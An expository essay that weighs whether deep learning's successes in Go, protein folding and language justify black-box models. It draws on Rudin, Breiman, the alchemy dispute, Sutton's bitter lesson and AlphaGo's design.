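# Do the successes of deep learning in games, protein folding and language justify black-box models?

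## What a black box is, and how the argument from success runs

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The field's most successful tool for more than a decade has been the deep neural network, a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Deep networks have beaten the best human players at Go, predicted the three-dimensional structures of proteins and learned to use ordinary language. Their builders can say exactly how they trained a network, but they can rarely explain why it gives a particular output.

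A model is a black box if people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. A transparent model, which many researchers call interpretable, is designed so that a person can follow how it works. Some people take the successes of deep networks as reason enough to accept black boxes, both in the fields where those networks succeeded and in others such as medicine or criminal justice. Whether they are reason enough depends on several separate claims, and people who disagree about the conclusion may be disputing different claims.

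### How a network learns, and why the result is hard to read

Suppose the task is to name the animal in a photograph. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers collect many pairs, each made of a picture and its correct label. The network that will process the pictures consists of small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and puts the total through a fixed function σ that works roughly as a threshold:

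output = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The output goes to neurons in the next layer. Engineers choose the number of layers and neurons before training. Training changes the weights and constants.

To train a network, researchers need a measure of its error, called the loss function. A common one is the squared difference between the correct answer and the network's answer. An algorithm called gradient descent works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For example, if a model multiplies its input by a single weight *w*, which starts at 0.5, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 3, the model gives 1 and the squared error is 4. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is −8, so a step of one tenth of the slope raises *w* to 1.3. The model now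 gives 2.6, and the squared error falls to 0.16. Training a large network repeats this process many times, adjusting millions or billions of weights at once. Game-playing systems get their error signal from wins and losses, and language systems get theirs from the next word of a text, but they also learn by adjusting weights. After training, the researchers try the network on a test set, which consists of examples they held back from training. They accept the network if it does well, and otherwise change the settings and train again.

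At no point does anyone have to know why a particular weight has the value it has.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that a deep network is fully transparent in a strictly mathematical sense, since anyone with the file can inspect every weight and rerun every calculation. But the weights don't translate into anything a reader can understand. Duede contrasts this with linear regression, where the prediction is a sum of terms and each coefficient belongs to a variable that somebody observed and named. If the variable is "number of prior arrests", its coefficient gives the effect of one more arrest. A weight deep inside a network connects two neurons, and nobody assigned a meaning to either of them. Drawing on the philosopher Kathleen Creel, Duede says a reader would need to know the high-level rules that turn input into output and how the weights carry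 out those rules. A reader of a network has neither, because training produced the rules and no programmer ever stated them.

Stein and Raidl call this problem prediction opacity and distinguish it from learning opacity, the lack of understanding of how the weights came to be what they are. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each update depends on the results of earlier updates, and the training data affect the whole process. Stein and Raidl argue that some learning opacity may be irreducible, because a training method without those properties would be a different kind of learning. But a person could find out what a network's weights compute without knowing how training produced them, even if, as they expect, progress on one problem would help with the other. The argument over black boxes is mostly about prediction opacity.

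### Secrecy, illiteracy and complexity

People also call systems opaque for reasons unrelated to neural networks. Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a commentary on her paper, pairs each with a remedy. Companies and governments may conceal how a system works, to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it; changes to secrecy law, or auditors with privileged access, would deal with that. Most people cannot read computer code, and education or specialist journalism would help them. Some systems work in a way that doesn't match human reasoning, so even an expert with full access cannot say which rules produced an output. The only remedy the commentary gives for this is to redesign the system so that it does not depend on the opaque mechanism.

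The commentary treats secrecy as the easiest difficulty to fix, at least in principle, because people created it on purpose. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) treats secrecy as the hardest to fix, and illiteracy and complexity as problems that tools for generating explanations can address. The disagreement depends on whether such explanations should be believed, which is a question about complexity.

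A system can be a black box just because it is secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is a trade secret, but its documentation suggests that a person could follow it if the company published it. A deep network with published weights isn't secret, but it is still a black box because it is too complex for a person to follow. Many commercial networks are both secret and complex, so the two complaints are easy to confuse. The successes of deep learning can at most excuse complexity, and have no bearing on whether a company should be allowed to hide a formula that people could otherwise read.

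Complexity is also a choice, at least for the organisation that selects the model. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that decision-makers control the degree of technical opacity when they pick an algorithm, and that opacity may suit them because it lets them avoid accountability. Even if nobody can explain the model, they could disclose the goal they built it for and the data they trained it on.

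### A readable model, and an explanation added afterwards

Rudin prints a complete model for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years. It comes to four lines:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
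- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. At λ = 0.01 a new rule gets in only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. So a transparent model can come from machine learning as much as a network does; the difference is that its designers made readability part of what the algorithm had to achieve.

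A defendant's lawyer can run this model on paper. She can also see what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge, and object to inputs such as the defendant's sex. If the model were a network with a billion weights, reading them at one per second would take about 32 years, and she still wouldn't have a rule to object to.

Many models fall between these two. Nobody could follow a rule list with a million lines, so a model's size matters more than its type. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, add that understanding depends on the audience, since an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a patient. Readability also depends on the data. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish tabular data, where each column already means something (age, number of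 past strokes), from raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little on its own. A short list of rules may be ideal for a table, but an image classifier that used only five pixels would be of little use. For images, Rudin, Chen and colleagues look instead to networks with a constrained design, such as those that compare parts of a new picture with parts of known ones.

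The other way to deal with opacity is to keep the black box and use a separate method to explain its predictions afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, describe the best-known methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around one case. SHAP uses a formula from cooperative game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that mattered most. Rudin and colleagues compare a saliency map to an estate agent who says only that the price of a house depends on the roof and the backyard. An interpretable model would be like an agent who also shows how they compare with those of similar houses and how that comparison led to the price.

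Rudin also has a more general objection to post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the black box everywhere, it could replace the black box. So any explanation worth having separately must be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%. Even where the outputs agree, the explanation may not describe how the model reached them, because two models can make nearly the same predictions from different inputs when those inputs are correlated. A rough explanation can still be useful to an engineer hunting for faults, though it would be no good to someone contesting a prison sentence. But a post-hoc explanation does not make a black box transparent, and an argument for accepting black boxes cannot assume that it does.

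### The argument from success

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Deep networks achieved something valuable in Go, protein structure prediction and language.
2. No transparent method could have matched them.
3. The gain outweighs the cost of opacity.
4. What holds in these domains holds in others.

A critic can reject any one of these and keep the rest, for instance by doubting the value of the achievement while accepting the account of how the networks did it. Winning at Go matters to Go players, and a high score on a test set is valuable only if the test measures something people want. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* makes a similar point about public decisions, where accuracy as data scientists define it is not always the best measure of a good decision.

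Most of the published dispute is about whether transparent methods can compete. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues state as a fact that performance trades off against transparency. Rudin calls the necessary trade-off a myth and reports never having met a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. A contest can show that no transparent method matched a network, but this is weaker than showing that none could have. How much weaker depends on how hard people tried to build one. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning don't try to build an interpretable model. Where that is true, the absence of a transparent rival is poor evidence that none is possible. It is much better evidence, though never proof, where capable people spent decades on readable methods and fell far short.

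The next premise is that the gain from using a black box outweighs the drawbacks of its opacity. That gain has to be measured against the best transparent alternative, so this premise depends on the previous one. If a readable model does equally well, even a small drawback outweighs the gain, though someone could still hold that the black box is better than having no system at all. The seriousness of the drawbacks varies enormously with use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) observes that AlphaGo, the program that beat the leading Go professionals, played a decisive move that no one understood at the time, and that its being a black box did not matter there. The same paper holds that trusting such a system by default in medical diagnosis would be irresponsible.

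Duede gives the most careful defence of opaque models based on scientific breakthroughs, but it is limited. In one of his cases, mathematicians suspected a link between two families of properties of knots. They trained a network to predict a property in one family from properties in the other, and its success suggested that the link was real. They then measured which inputs mattered most to the predictions and used those to frame a conjecture. The proof of the conjecture did not depend on the network's accuracy, so opacity was not a problem. The mathematicians had used the network only to decide where to look. Duede thinks opacity does get in the way of justifying a finding when scientists treat the output itself as the finding. His example is protein folding, so his defence does not cover one of the three famous successes.

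*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports Emily Sullivan's view that scientific understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a shortage of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to model, rather than by complexity as such. If she is right, scientists can make up for some opacity with outside evidence, without examining the model's inner workings.

The step people most often leave unstated is the one from these domains to others. Belle (2019), in *The Quest for Interpretable and Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, describes a widespread trend, inspired by successes such as AlphaGo, to apply the same techniques broadly. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* objects that the field developed around low-stakes decisions, such as reading handwriting and placing online advertisements, and that decisions where even one error may be too many need different handling. A person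 can fully accept black boxes for Go, protein folding and language and still reject them for bail decisions.

Without that step, the argument supports only the conclusion that a particular model is acceptable for a particular use. The step makes the conclusion general, so that opaque models become the default and others must argue against them. Rudin has suggested the opposite default for certain high-stakes decisions, a rule against deploying a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Every success that deep learning has had is compatible with both defaults.

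Four questions make the premises easier to test in each case. The first is how much better the network performed than the best transparent alternative on the same task, which a comparison with human experts or older black boxes doesn't show. The second is whether people can check the outputs without understanding the model. Rudin and colleagues themselves say that interpretability is probably unnecessary where humans can verify or correct the result afterwards, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. The third is what harm opacity caused, through errors that nobody caught or decisions that nobody could contest. The fourth is what later study has revealed about how the model works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internals, and whatever they find reduces the opacity that needs justifying. The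 remaining premise, that the lesson carries over, depends on how similar the answers are across domains.

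## How measured performance became the field's standard of justification

According to the argument from success, a good score is a reason to accept a model. Most twentieth-century statisticians would first have asked what the model assumed about the world. In his paper *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) argued for putting the score first. The paper and the replies published with it already contain much of the later debate over black boxes.

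### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman had spent thirteen years as a consultant, working on problems such as forecasting the next day's ozone levels, before he joined the statistics department at Berkeley. He pictured nature as a box, with inputs *x* going in and outcomes *y* coming out. Statisticians in what he called the data modelling culture write down a guess at what happens inside the box, for instance

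*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₘ*x*ₘ + random noise

People in the data modelling culture estimate a model's coefficients and read them as facts about the world. People in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the process that generated the data as unknown and look for any function that predicts the outcome *y* well on new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data modelling culture.

Breiman complained that a model's coefficients describe the model, and describe nature only if the model resembles it. The usual checks for resemblance were weak. When he simulated data in seven dimensions with a controlled amount of nonlinearity, the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Models that passed the checks could also disagree with each other. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations will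 have nearly the same error but differ on which variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same incident. (Rudin has since used the effect to argue for transparent models, since if many models predict equally well, some may be readable.) Breiman preferred to test a model by predicting held-out cases, because that compares its output with nature's directly.

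An algorithmic model did not have to be opaque. Breiman had helped to develop decision trees, which sort cases through a branching series of questions, and he graded them A+ for interpretability. When he used one to explain delays in criminal cases to a group of Colorado judges, he overheard one judge tell another that he had known the people in District N were dragging their feet. But Breiman gave single trees only a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine the votes of perhaps a hundred slightly different trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

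The accuracy gained by giving up interpretability depended on the data. On a letter-recognition task, a random forest cut the test error from a single decision tree's 12.4% to 3.4%. The error fell from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data.

Breiman's most detailed example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that everyone survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, the standard readable method in medicine, had an error of 17.4%, and his random forest had an error of 12.3%. To see which variables mattered to the forest, he scrambled the values of one at a time and measured how much worse its predictions became. Two closely correlated variables stood out, either of which carried nearly all the predictive information. The regression coefficients had pointed to different variables. Breiman concluded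 that the more accurate model also gave better information, so researchers should aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works.

By Breiman's own figures, though, the gap between the black box and a good readable model was smaller than the headline comparison suggests. A logistic regression using just one of the two variables had an error of 15.7%, which was lower than the full regression's and 3.4 percentage points higher than the forest's, a difference of about five patients. But Breiman found that readable model with the forest's help, much as the mathematicians in Duede's knot example used a network to decide where to look.

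He did not mind giving outsiders simplified explanations. In his rejoinder he described an investment firm that chose stocks with large neural networks. The firm fitted simple decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed the trees to clients, who were satisfied. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to those trees.

Breiman had listed David Cox's model for survival times among medicine's unexamined defaults. In his reply to Breiman, Cox said that people often want predictions about conditions unlike those in the data. He mentioned the future course of the variant CJD epidemic in Britain, and what would happen to American cancer rates if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. A test set can't check such predictions, because its cases come from the same conditions as the training data. Cox accepted that a black box might be better for short-term economic forecasts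 or real-time flood warnings. Breiman agreed with him about predictions for new conditions, where he thought it reasonable to combine a simple model with scientific knowledge.

Brad Efron distrusted the scores. He wrote that new methods always look better than old ones because it is easy to cheat by accident, by choosing favourable examples or tuning the old method less carefully. He also thought complicated methods were harder to criticise. Breiman replied that he had gone to a neural-network conference in 1992 as a sceptic and left convinced, after seeing networks beat everything else on one problem after another. But those were the kind of comparisons Efron distrusted, so this doesn't really answer his objection. Efron added that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office only needs a program that reads addresses correctly, but the doctor who first studied the hepatitis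 data also wanted to understand the disease.

Twenty years later, in an article also called *The Two Cultures*, Robert Kass still thought that Breiman had mistaken one component of science for the whole. (Noam Chomsky and Peter Norvig had a similar argument about language.) Researchers have nonetheless moved toward Breiman's position. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that since 2015 the use of deep learning and AI has grown faster than overall scientific output in all four broad domains it examined, while linear and logistic regression have stagnated or fallen behind. Logistic regression remains firmly established in medicine.

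### Shared tests and the 2012 ImageNet result

Shared benchmarks partly answer Efron's worry about unfair comparisons, because everyone uses the same data and each team tunes its own method. Researchers worked without such benchmarks for a long time. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language-technology researchers remembered a community small enough for everybody to know each other. It was funded by "patient money" from DARPA, the American defence research agency, which asked for no deliverables. Researchers showed each other demonstrations, and they considered a result good if it made people exclaim that no machine had ever done that before.

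In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, the sociologists of science Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews, archives and computational analysis to write a history of AI research up to 2021. In their account, the early field had many competing theories of thinking machines and no agreed way to choose between them. Funders lost patience in the 1980s, and the American government pushed researchers towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest.

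A benchmark consists of a published training set and test set for a task. Competitors report their scores on the test set, so outsiders can see who is ahead and newcomers can compete without persuading anyone of a theory. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) credits David Aha, then a graduate student, with creating an online repository at UCI that made many such datasets freely available. Most of Breiman's comparisons used data from that repository.

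Statisticians had reason to distrust scores from reused test sets. A test set gives a fair measurement the first time, but if people keep trying variants and publishing the best, some of the winners will just be lucky. If 1,000 programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the best of them will get about 55% right. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* remarks that statistical doctrine called for locking test sets in a vault, whereas machine learning researchers put them on the internet, and that the practice shouldn't have worked but did. Luck of this size can explain a narrow lead on a small test, but not a very large lead.

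In the ImageNet contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, programs had five guesses to identify the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories. In 2012 a deep network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, later called AlexNet, got all five guesses wrong on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes AlexNet as the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning. Until then, mainstream researchers had widely regarded deep networks as computationally impractical and lacking in theoretical elegance. Graphics processors made the computation practical, and after AlexNet's result few people cared about the lack of elegance.

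The gap of almost 11 points is often treated as the accuracy lost by doing without deep learning, which is fair for image recognition in 2012. It doesn't measure the accuracy lost by requiring transparency, because the leading rivals were opaque too. They fed large numbers of hand-designed image features into statistical classifiers, and nobody could have followed one of their decisions the way a lawyer can follow a four-line rule list.

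Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning then took over the field without any major intellectual advance, because it benefited more than other methods from large datasets and faster computers. They call the result an epistemic monoculture, comparing the field to a farm that grows a single very productive crop. If prestigious journals and conferences want record accuracy, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review that draws on their work, lists approaches that faded quickly after about 2014, including Bayesian networks, boosting and support vector machines. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, adds that opacity strengthened the role of benchmarks, because reviewers who can't judge a model by reading it have little to go on except its score.

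If researchers built their careers on raising accuracy, few had reason to spend years developing readable models, which weakens the claim that no such model could have matched the networks. But the monoculture can't be the whole explanation. Boosting and support vector machines weren't readable either, so their decline isn't evidence that the field abandoned promising transparent models. Koch and Peterson themselves credit the narrow focus on measured accuracy with most of the field's dramatic progress.

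### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted a prize at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht a decade earlier. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He meant this partly as praise, since alchemists made real discoveries in metalworking and glassmaking. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold and that leeches were a good treatment for disease.

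His evidence concerned how researchers train networks. He showed a very simple network, with two layers and no thresholds, learning a linear relationship. Gradient descent slowed almost to a halt well short of the answer, though an older optimisation method found it quickly. He also pointed to batch normalisation, a rescaling step that engineers add between layers to speed up training. Its inventors had explained why it works, but Rahimi said that nobody had established whether they were right. He also described a team whose model stopped working after somebody changed how the underlying software rounded numbers. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as writing, "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine," but he argued that people were now building systems that mattered much more. He and several colleagues later suggested some remedies, such as removing the parts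 of a new algorithm one at a time to see which of them contribute to its performance.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, was offended. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he agreed that understanding is good but argued that it usually comes after invention. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics, he argued, because theorists don't take up a complicated phenomenon until it has practical importance. He wrote that complaining about the lack of theory was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. He also thought such complaints were dangerous, because researchers had already abandoned neural networks once, for over ten years, in favour of methods with mathematical guarantees. He compared those researchers to someone who looks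 for lost car keys under a street light, knowing that they are somewhere else.

LeCun's history of his field is only half right. Researchers did prefer methods they could prove things about, but neural networks also scored worse in Breiman's paper. On a set of handwritten postcode digits, a carefully designed network had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 4.1% for a support vector machine. Someone who cared only about test results in 2001 might well have dropped neural networks too.

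The dates support LeCun's point that the steam engine came before its theory. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712, Watt patented his separate condenser in 1769, and Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics in 1824. Waiting for Carnot would have meant more than a century without steam power. But Watt's engine was not a black box. He lacked a theory of heat, but he could follow each stroke from the boiler to the piston, and he found his improvement by measuring how much steam the old design wasted in reheating its cylinder. The Wright brothers also tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel before their first powered flight. The builders of a trained network understand much less about how it works. If LeCun is right, his examples justify using a training method before anyone has a theory of why it works, but they don't justify relying on a particular trained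 model when nobody can follow its decisions.

Steam power also harmed people. Boilers on American riverboats exploded so often that the federal government paid for research into the causes in the 1830s, and in 1852 Congress required inspectors to test boilers under pressure. Passengers kept travelling by steamboat in the meantime, and they got tests and inspections long before there was a complete theory. Supporters of measured performance would recommend roughly the same approach for AI.

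Regulators and scientists have sometimes been stricter. After a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, the airline grounded the fleet, modified everything that engineers thought might be to blame, and resumed flights in March without knowing the cause. Another Comet broke up about two weeks later. The aircraft then stayed out of service while investigators repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a water tank until it split, which pointed to metal fatigue. Molecular biologists went further in 1974, when they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA before anyone had been hurt. They resumed once they had agreed on containment rules. In both cases, people wanted to know enough about one particular danger to control it, but they did not wait for a complete theory.

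Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) makes a different comparison, with cryptography before it had a mathematical theory, a period its author also likens to alchemy. A cipher can have a perfect record until someone breaks it, so past performance is a poor guide when an opponent can look for cases that the tests left out.

### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

LeCun defended working without a theory as a stage that engineers pass through. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, suggested in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that trying to build in understanding can be a mistake. He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly put their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first but later held them back. General methods that could use more computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually overtook those programs.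 He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He considered the contents of minds hopelessly complex and thought researchers should build systems that can discover that complexity for themselves.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in "A Better Lesson", that people had supplied far more of the ingenuity than Sutton acknowledged. Convolutional networks such as AlexNet recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture partly because their designers built that ability in. Engineers still had to design an architecture for each kind of problem. Brooks also objected that networks needed far more examples than a child does and used large amounts of energy, while the growth in computing power that Sutton relied on was slowing.

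Later work on vision partly supported both Sutton and Brooks. In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, an image network that leaves out most of the built-in structure Brooks had in mind. It matched or beat convolutional networks when trained on enough images, which favours Sutton, but it needed a huge number of them.

Sutton's lesson probably counts against transparent models that experts write by hand. It applies less to transparent models that an algorithm learns from data, such as Rudin's four-line rule list, because Sutton's history covers only cases in which learning beat hand-coded knowledge.

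### Chapman and Soares on AI as a science

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, mostly rejects measured performance as a justification for black-box models. In *Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful, Part 2*, Arnold and Chapman (2024) describe neural networks as extremely expensive, poorly understood, "unfixably unreliable", deceptive, data hungry and inherently limited, and conclude that they are simply bad. Chapman proposes doing AI as science and engineering instead. *Do AI As Science And Engineering Instead* (2024) says that investigations the field has neglected could reveal the risks of current systems and lead to safer ones. *Do AI As Engineering Instead* (2024) denies that current practice counts as engineering, even when its aims are practical, because it lacks a basis in scientific understanding.

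In *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an essay on his site Meaningness, he observes that AI researchers can run perfectly repeatable experiments under perfectly controlled conditions, an advantage that almost no other science has. Yet, he complains, a typical paper reports that a certain kind of network got a certain percentage right on a certain task. Without a hypothesis, readers can't learn from such a result why the network succeeded or when it will fail.

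Some of these charges are stronger than others. Networks have kept gaining abilities since Chapman wrote, which counts against the claim that they are inherently limited. Their cost is a reason to look for cheaper methods, and whether it is worth paying depends on what a network does. The charge that networks are poorly understood is harder to dismiss, because a network's scores can improve without anyone understanding it better. But Chapman's word "unfixably" is too strong, because we can't rule out a fix for the failures if nobody knows why they happen.

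Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related claim in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He wrote that back when AI didn't work very well, it was a science, because people were trying to develop a theory of cognition. In his account they failed, and most of their successors train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without hoping to understand minds. He takes Sutton's lesson to suggest that the fastest route to more powerful systems will continue to reveal little about how they work. That worries him because he thinks people will need such understanding to make very capable systems safe. He makes an exception for mechanistic interpretability researchers, who he says are laying a foundation for a future science.

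Several readers disagreed with Soares in comments collected in *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. One compared this view to claiming that aerodynamics stopped being a science when people started building planes. Another found it odd to call the field less scientific now that it has working machine intelligence to study, when a theory's standing used to depend mostly on its proposer's status. A third thought that Soares was using a physicist's idea of science, and that any definition broad enough to include chemistry would also have to include AI.

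His defenders answered that inelegance wasn't the problem. Chemists can predict and explain a great deal with their untidy rules, whereas nobody can predict or explain nearly as much about a particular network. One defender likened machine learning to ancient cookery and medicine. The disagreement about safety is narrower than the one about the word "science". *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a companion page to Soares's later book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that engineers who don't understand an AI have far less control over how it behaves. One commenter on the 2023 post had already questioned how much understanding that takes. He argued that rewriting a network as a clean, efficient program would require a detailed grasp of its algorithms, but a much coarser theory might be enough to predict whether it will behave well in new situations.

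## Go, chess and poker

Deep learning's most famous successes are in games, which also allow some of the cleanest measurements because two programs can play each other a thousand times under the same conditions. The advantage of neural networks differs greatly between games. In Go, programs without deep networks had never come close to the level of the best professionals. In chess, a program with hand-written rules for evaluating positions beat the world champion in 1997. In poker, two programs beat top professionals without using deep networks.

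### How AlphaGo chooses a move

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. In principle, a computer could play perfectly by checking every possible continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports that a player typically has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That comes to roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences of moves in Go and 10¹²³ in chess. A program therefore has to ignore most moves and stop looking ahead long before the end of the game, and it needs good judgement to do either. AlphaGo, which Silver, Huang and colleagues built at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gets that judgement from two neural networks.

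The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. The team trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move a strong human had played. It was right 57.0% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. This happened because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the data contained far fewer independent examples than positions. The team then had an improved policy network play millions of games against itself, took one position from each, and trained the value network on those. The two errors were then almost equal, at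 0.226 and 0.234.

A tree search combines the networks. It keeps a record of the continuations it has explored, with three numbers for each move: *P*, the policy network's probability; *N*, how many times the search has tried the move; and *Q*, the average result of those tries. One round of the search has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest *Q* + *u*, where *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*). Repeat this in each position that follows until you reach one that is not yet in the record.
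2. Run the policy network on the new position to get probabilities for its moves.
3. Estimate who is winning there. AlphaGo averages the value network's output with the result of one quick game, which a much simpler policy plays out to the end.
4. Use the estimate to update *N* and *Q* for every move along the path.

The bonus makes the search try moves it has rarely tried. If a move has a probability of 0.4 and the search has tried it nine times, its bonus is proportional to 0.04. An untried move with a probability of 0.1 gets a bonus proportional to 0.1, so the search will try it next unless the first move's results have been clearly better. After many rounds, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

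*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, a simpler successor to AlphaGo that learned without any human games. One network produces both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win, and the search doesn't play out quick games. The program starts with random weights and plays against itself. In each position, the search usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimate towards the actual result of the game. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. AlphaZero applies nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and DeepMind gave it no knowledge of either game beyond the rules.

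A person can read much of such a program. The rules of the game are explicit, the search follows a short formula, and anyone can print the numbers it stored. DeepMind did this for a position from an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion, and showed the continuation AlphaGo predicted. Fan had played a different reply, but in his commentary after the game he preferred AlphaGo's. The networks are not readable in this way. Someone can see that AlphaGo chose a move because the positions after it had high estimates, but not why the value network gave them those estimates.

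### The gap in Go

Researchers usually compare game programs on the Elo scale, which turns results into ratings. If one player is rated *D* points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A player rated 200 points higher should win about 76 games in 100, because 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)) is about 0.76. Each further 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten.

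Before AlphaGo, the strongest Go programs were Crazy Stone and Zen. Like AlphaGo, they used tree search, but they judged positions by playing out thousands of quick games and chose plausible moves with fairly simple models of human expert play. They played at the level of strong amateurs. AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against these and other programs. When DeepMind gave the opponents four free moves at the start, AlphaGo still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. It beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and in March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. AlphaGo Zero then won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

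AlphaGo's 495 games against other programs matter more to the argument from success than its match with Lee. Those programs were only partly transparent. Pachi, another of the opponents, simulated 100,000 games for each move, too many for anyone to follow, even if the judgement behind each one was simple. People had tried to write a readable program, but none played well enough to make a closer comparison possible. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful heuristics for it, whereas the hand-built approach worked well in chess and shogi. Go therefore strongly supports the claim that no transparent method could have matched the networks.

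AlphaGo Zero needed its readable search as well as its network to reach superhuman strength. Its rating was 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when the network simply played its most probable move. By the Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind would win about one game in 200,000, which is too rare to check by playing. Earlier programs that used search without deep networks had reached strong amateur level, and AlphaGo Zero's network without search was slightly weaker than the program that beat Fan Hui.

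### Chess had a readable champion

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe Deep Blue and its successors in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Strong players and programmers chose features of a position that matter, such as the safety of the king, and gave each a carefully tuned weight. The program added up the weighted features to judge a position, and it searched as many positions as it could. Such programs kept improving for two more decades. Deep Blue won by search but relied on human knowledge to judge positions, although Sutton cites chess as a victory for general methods over human knowledge.

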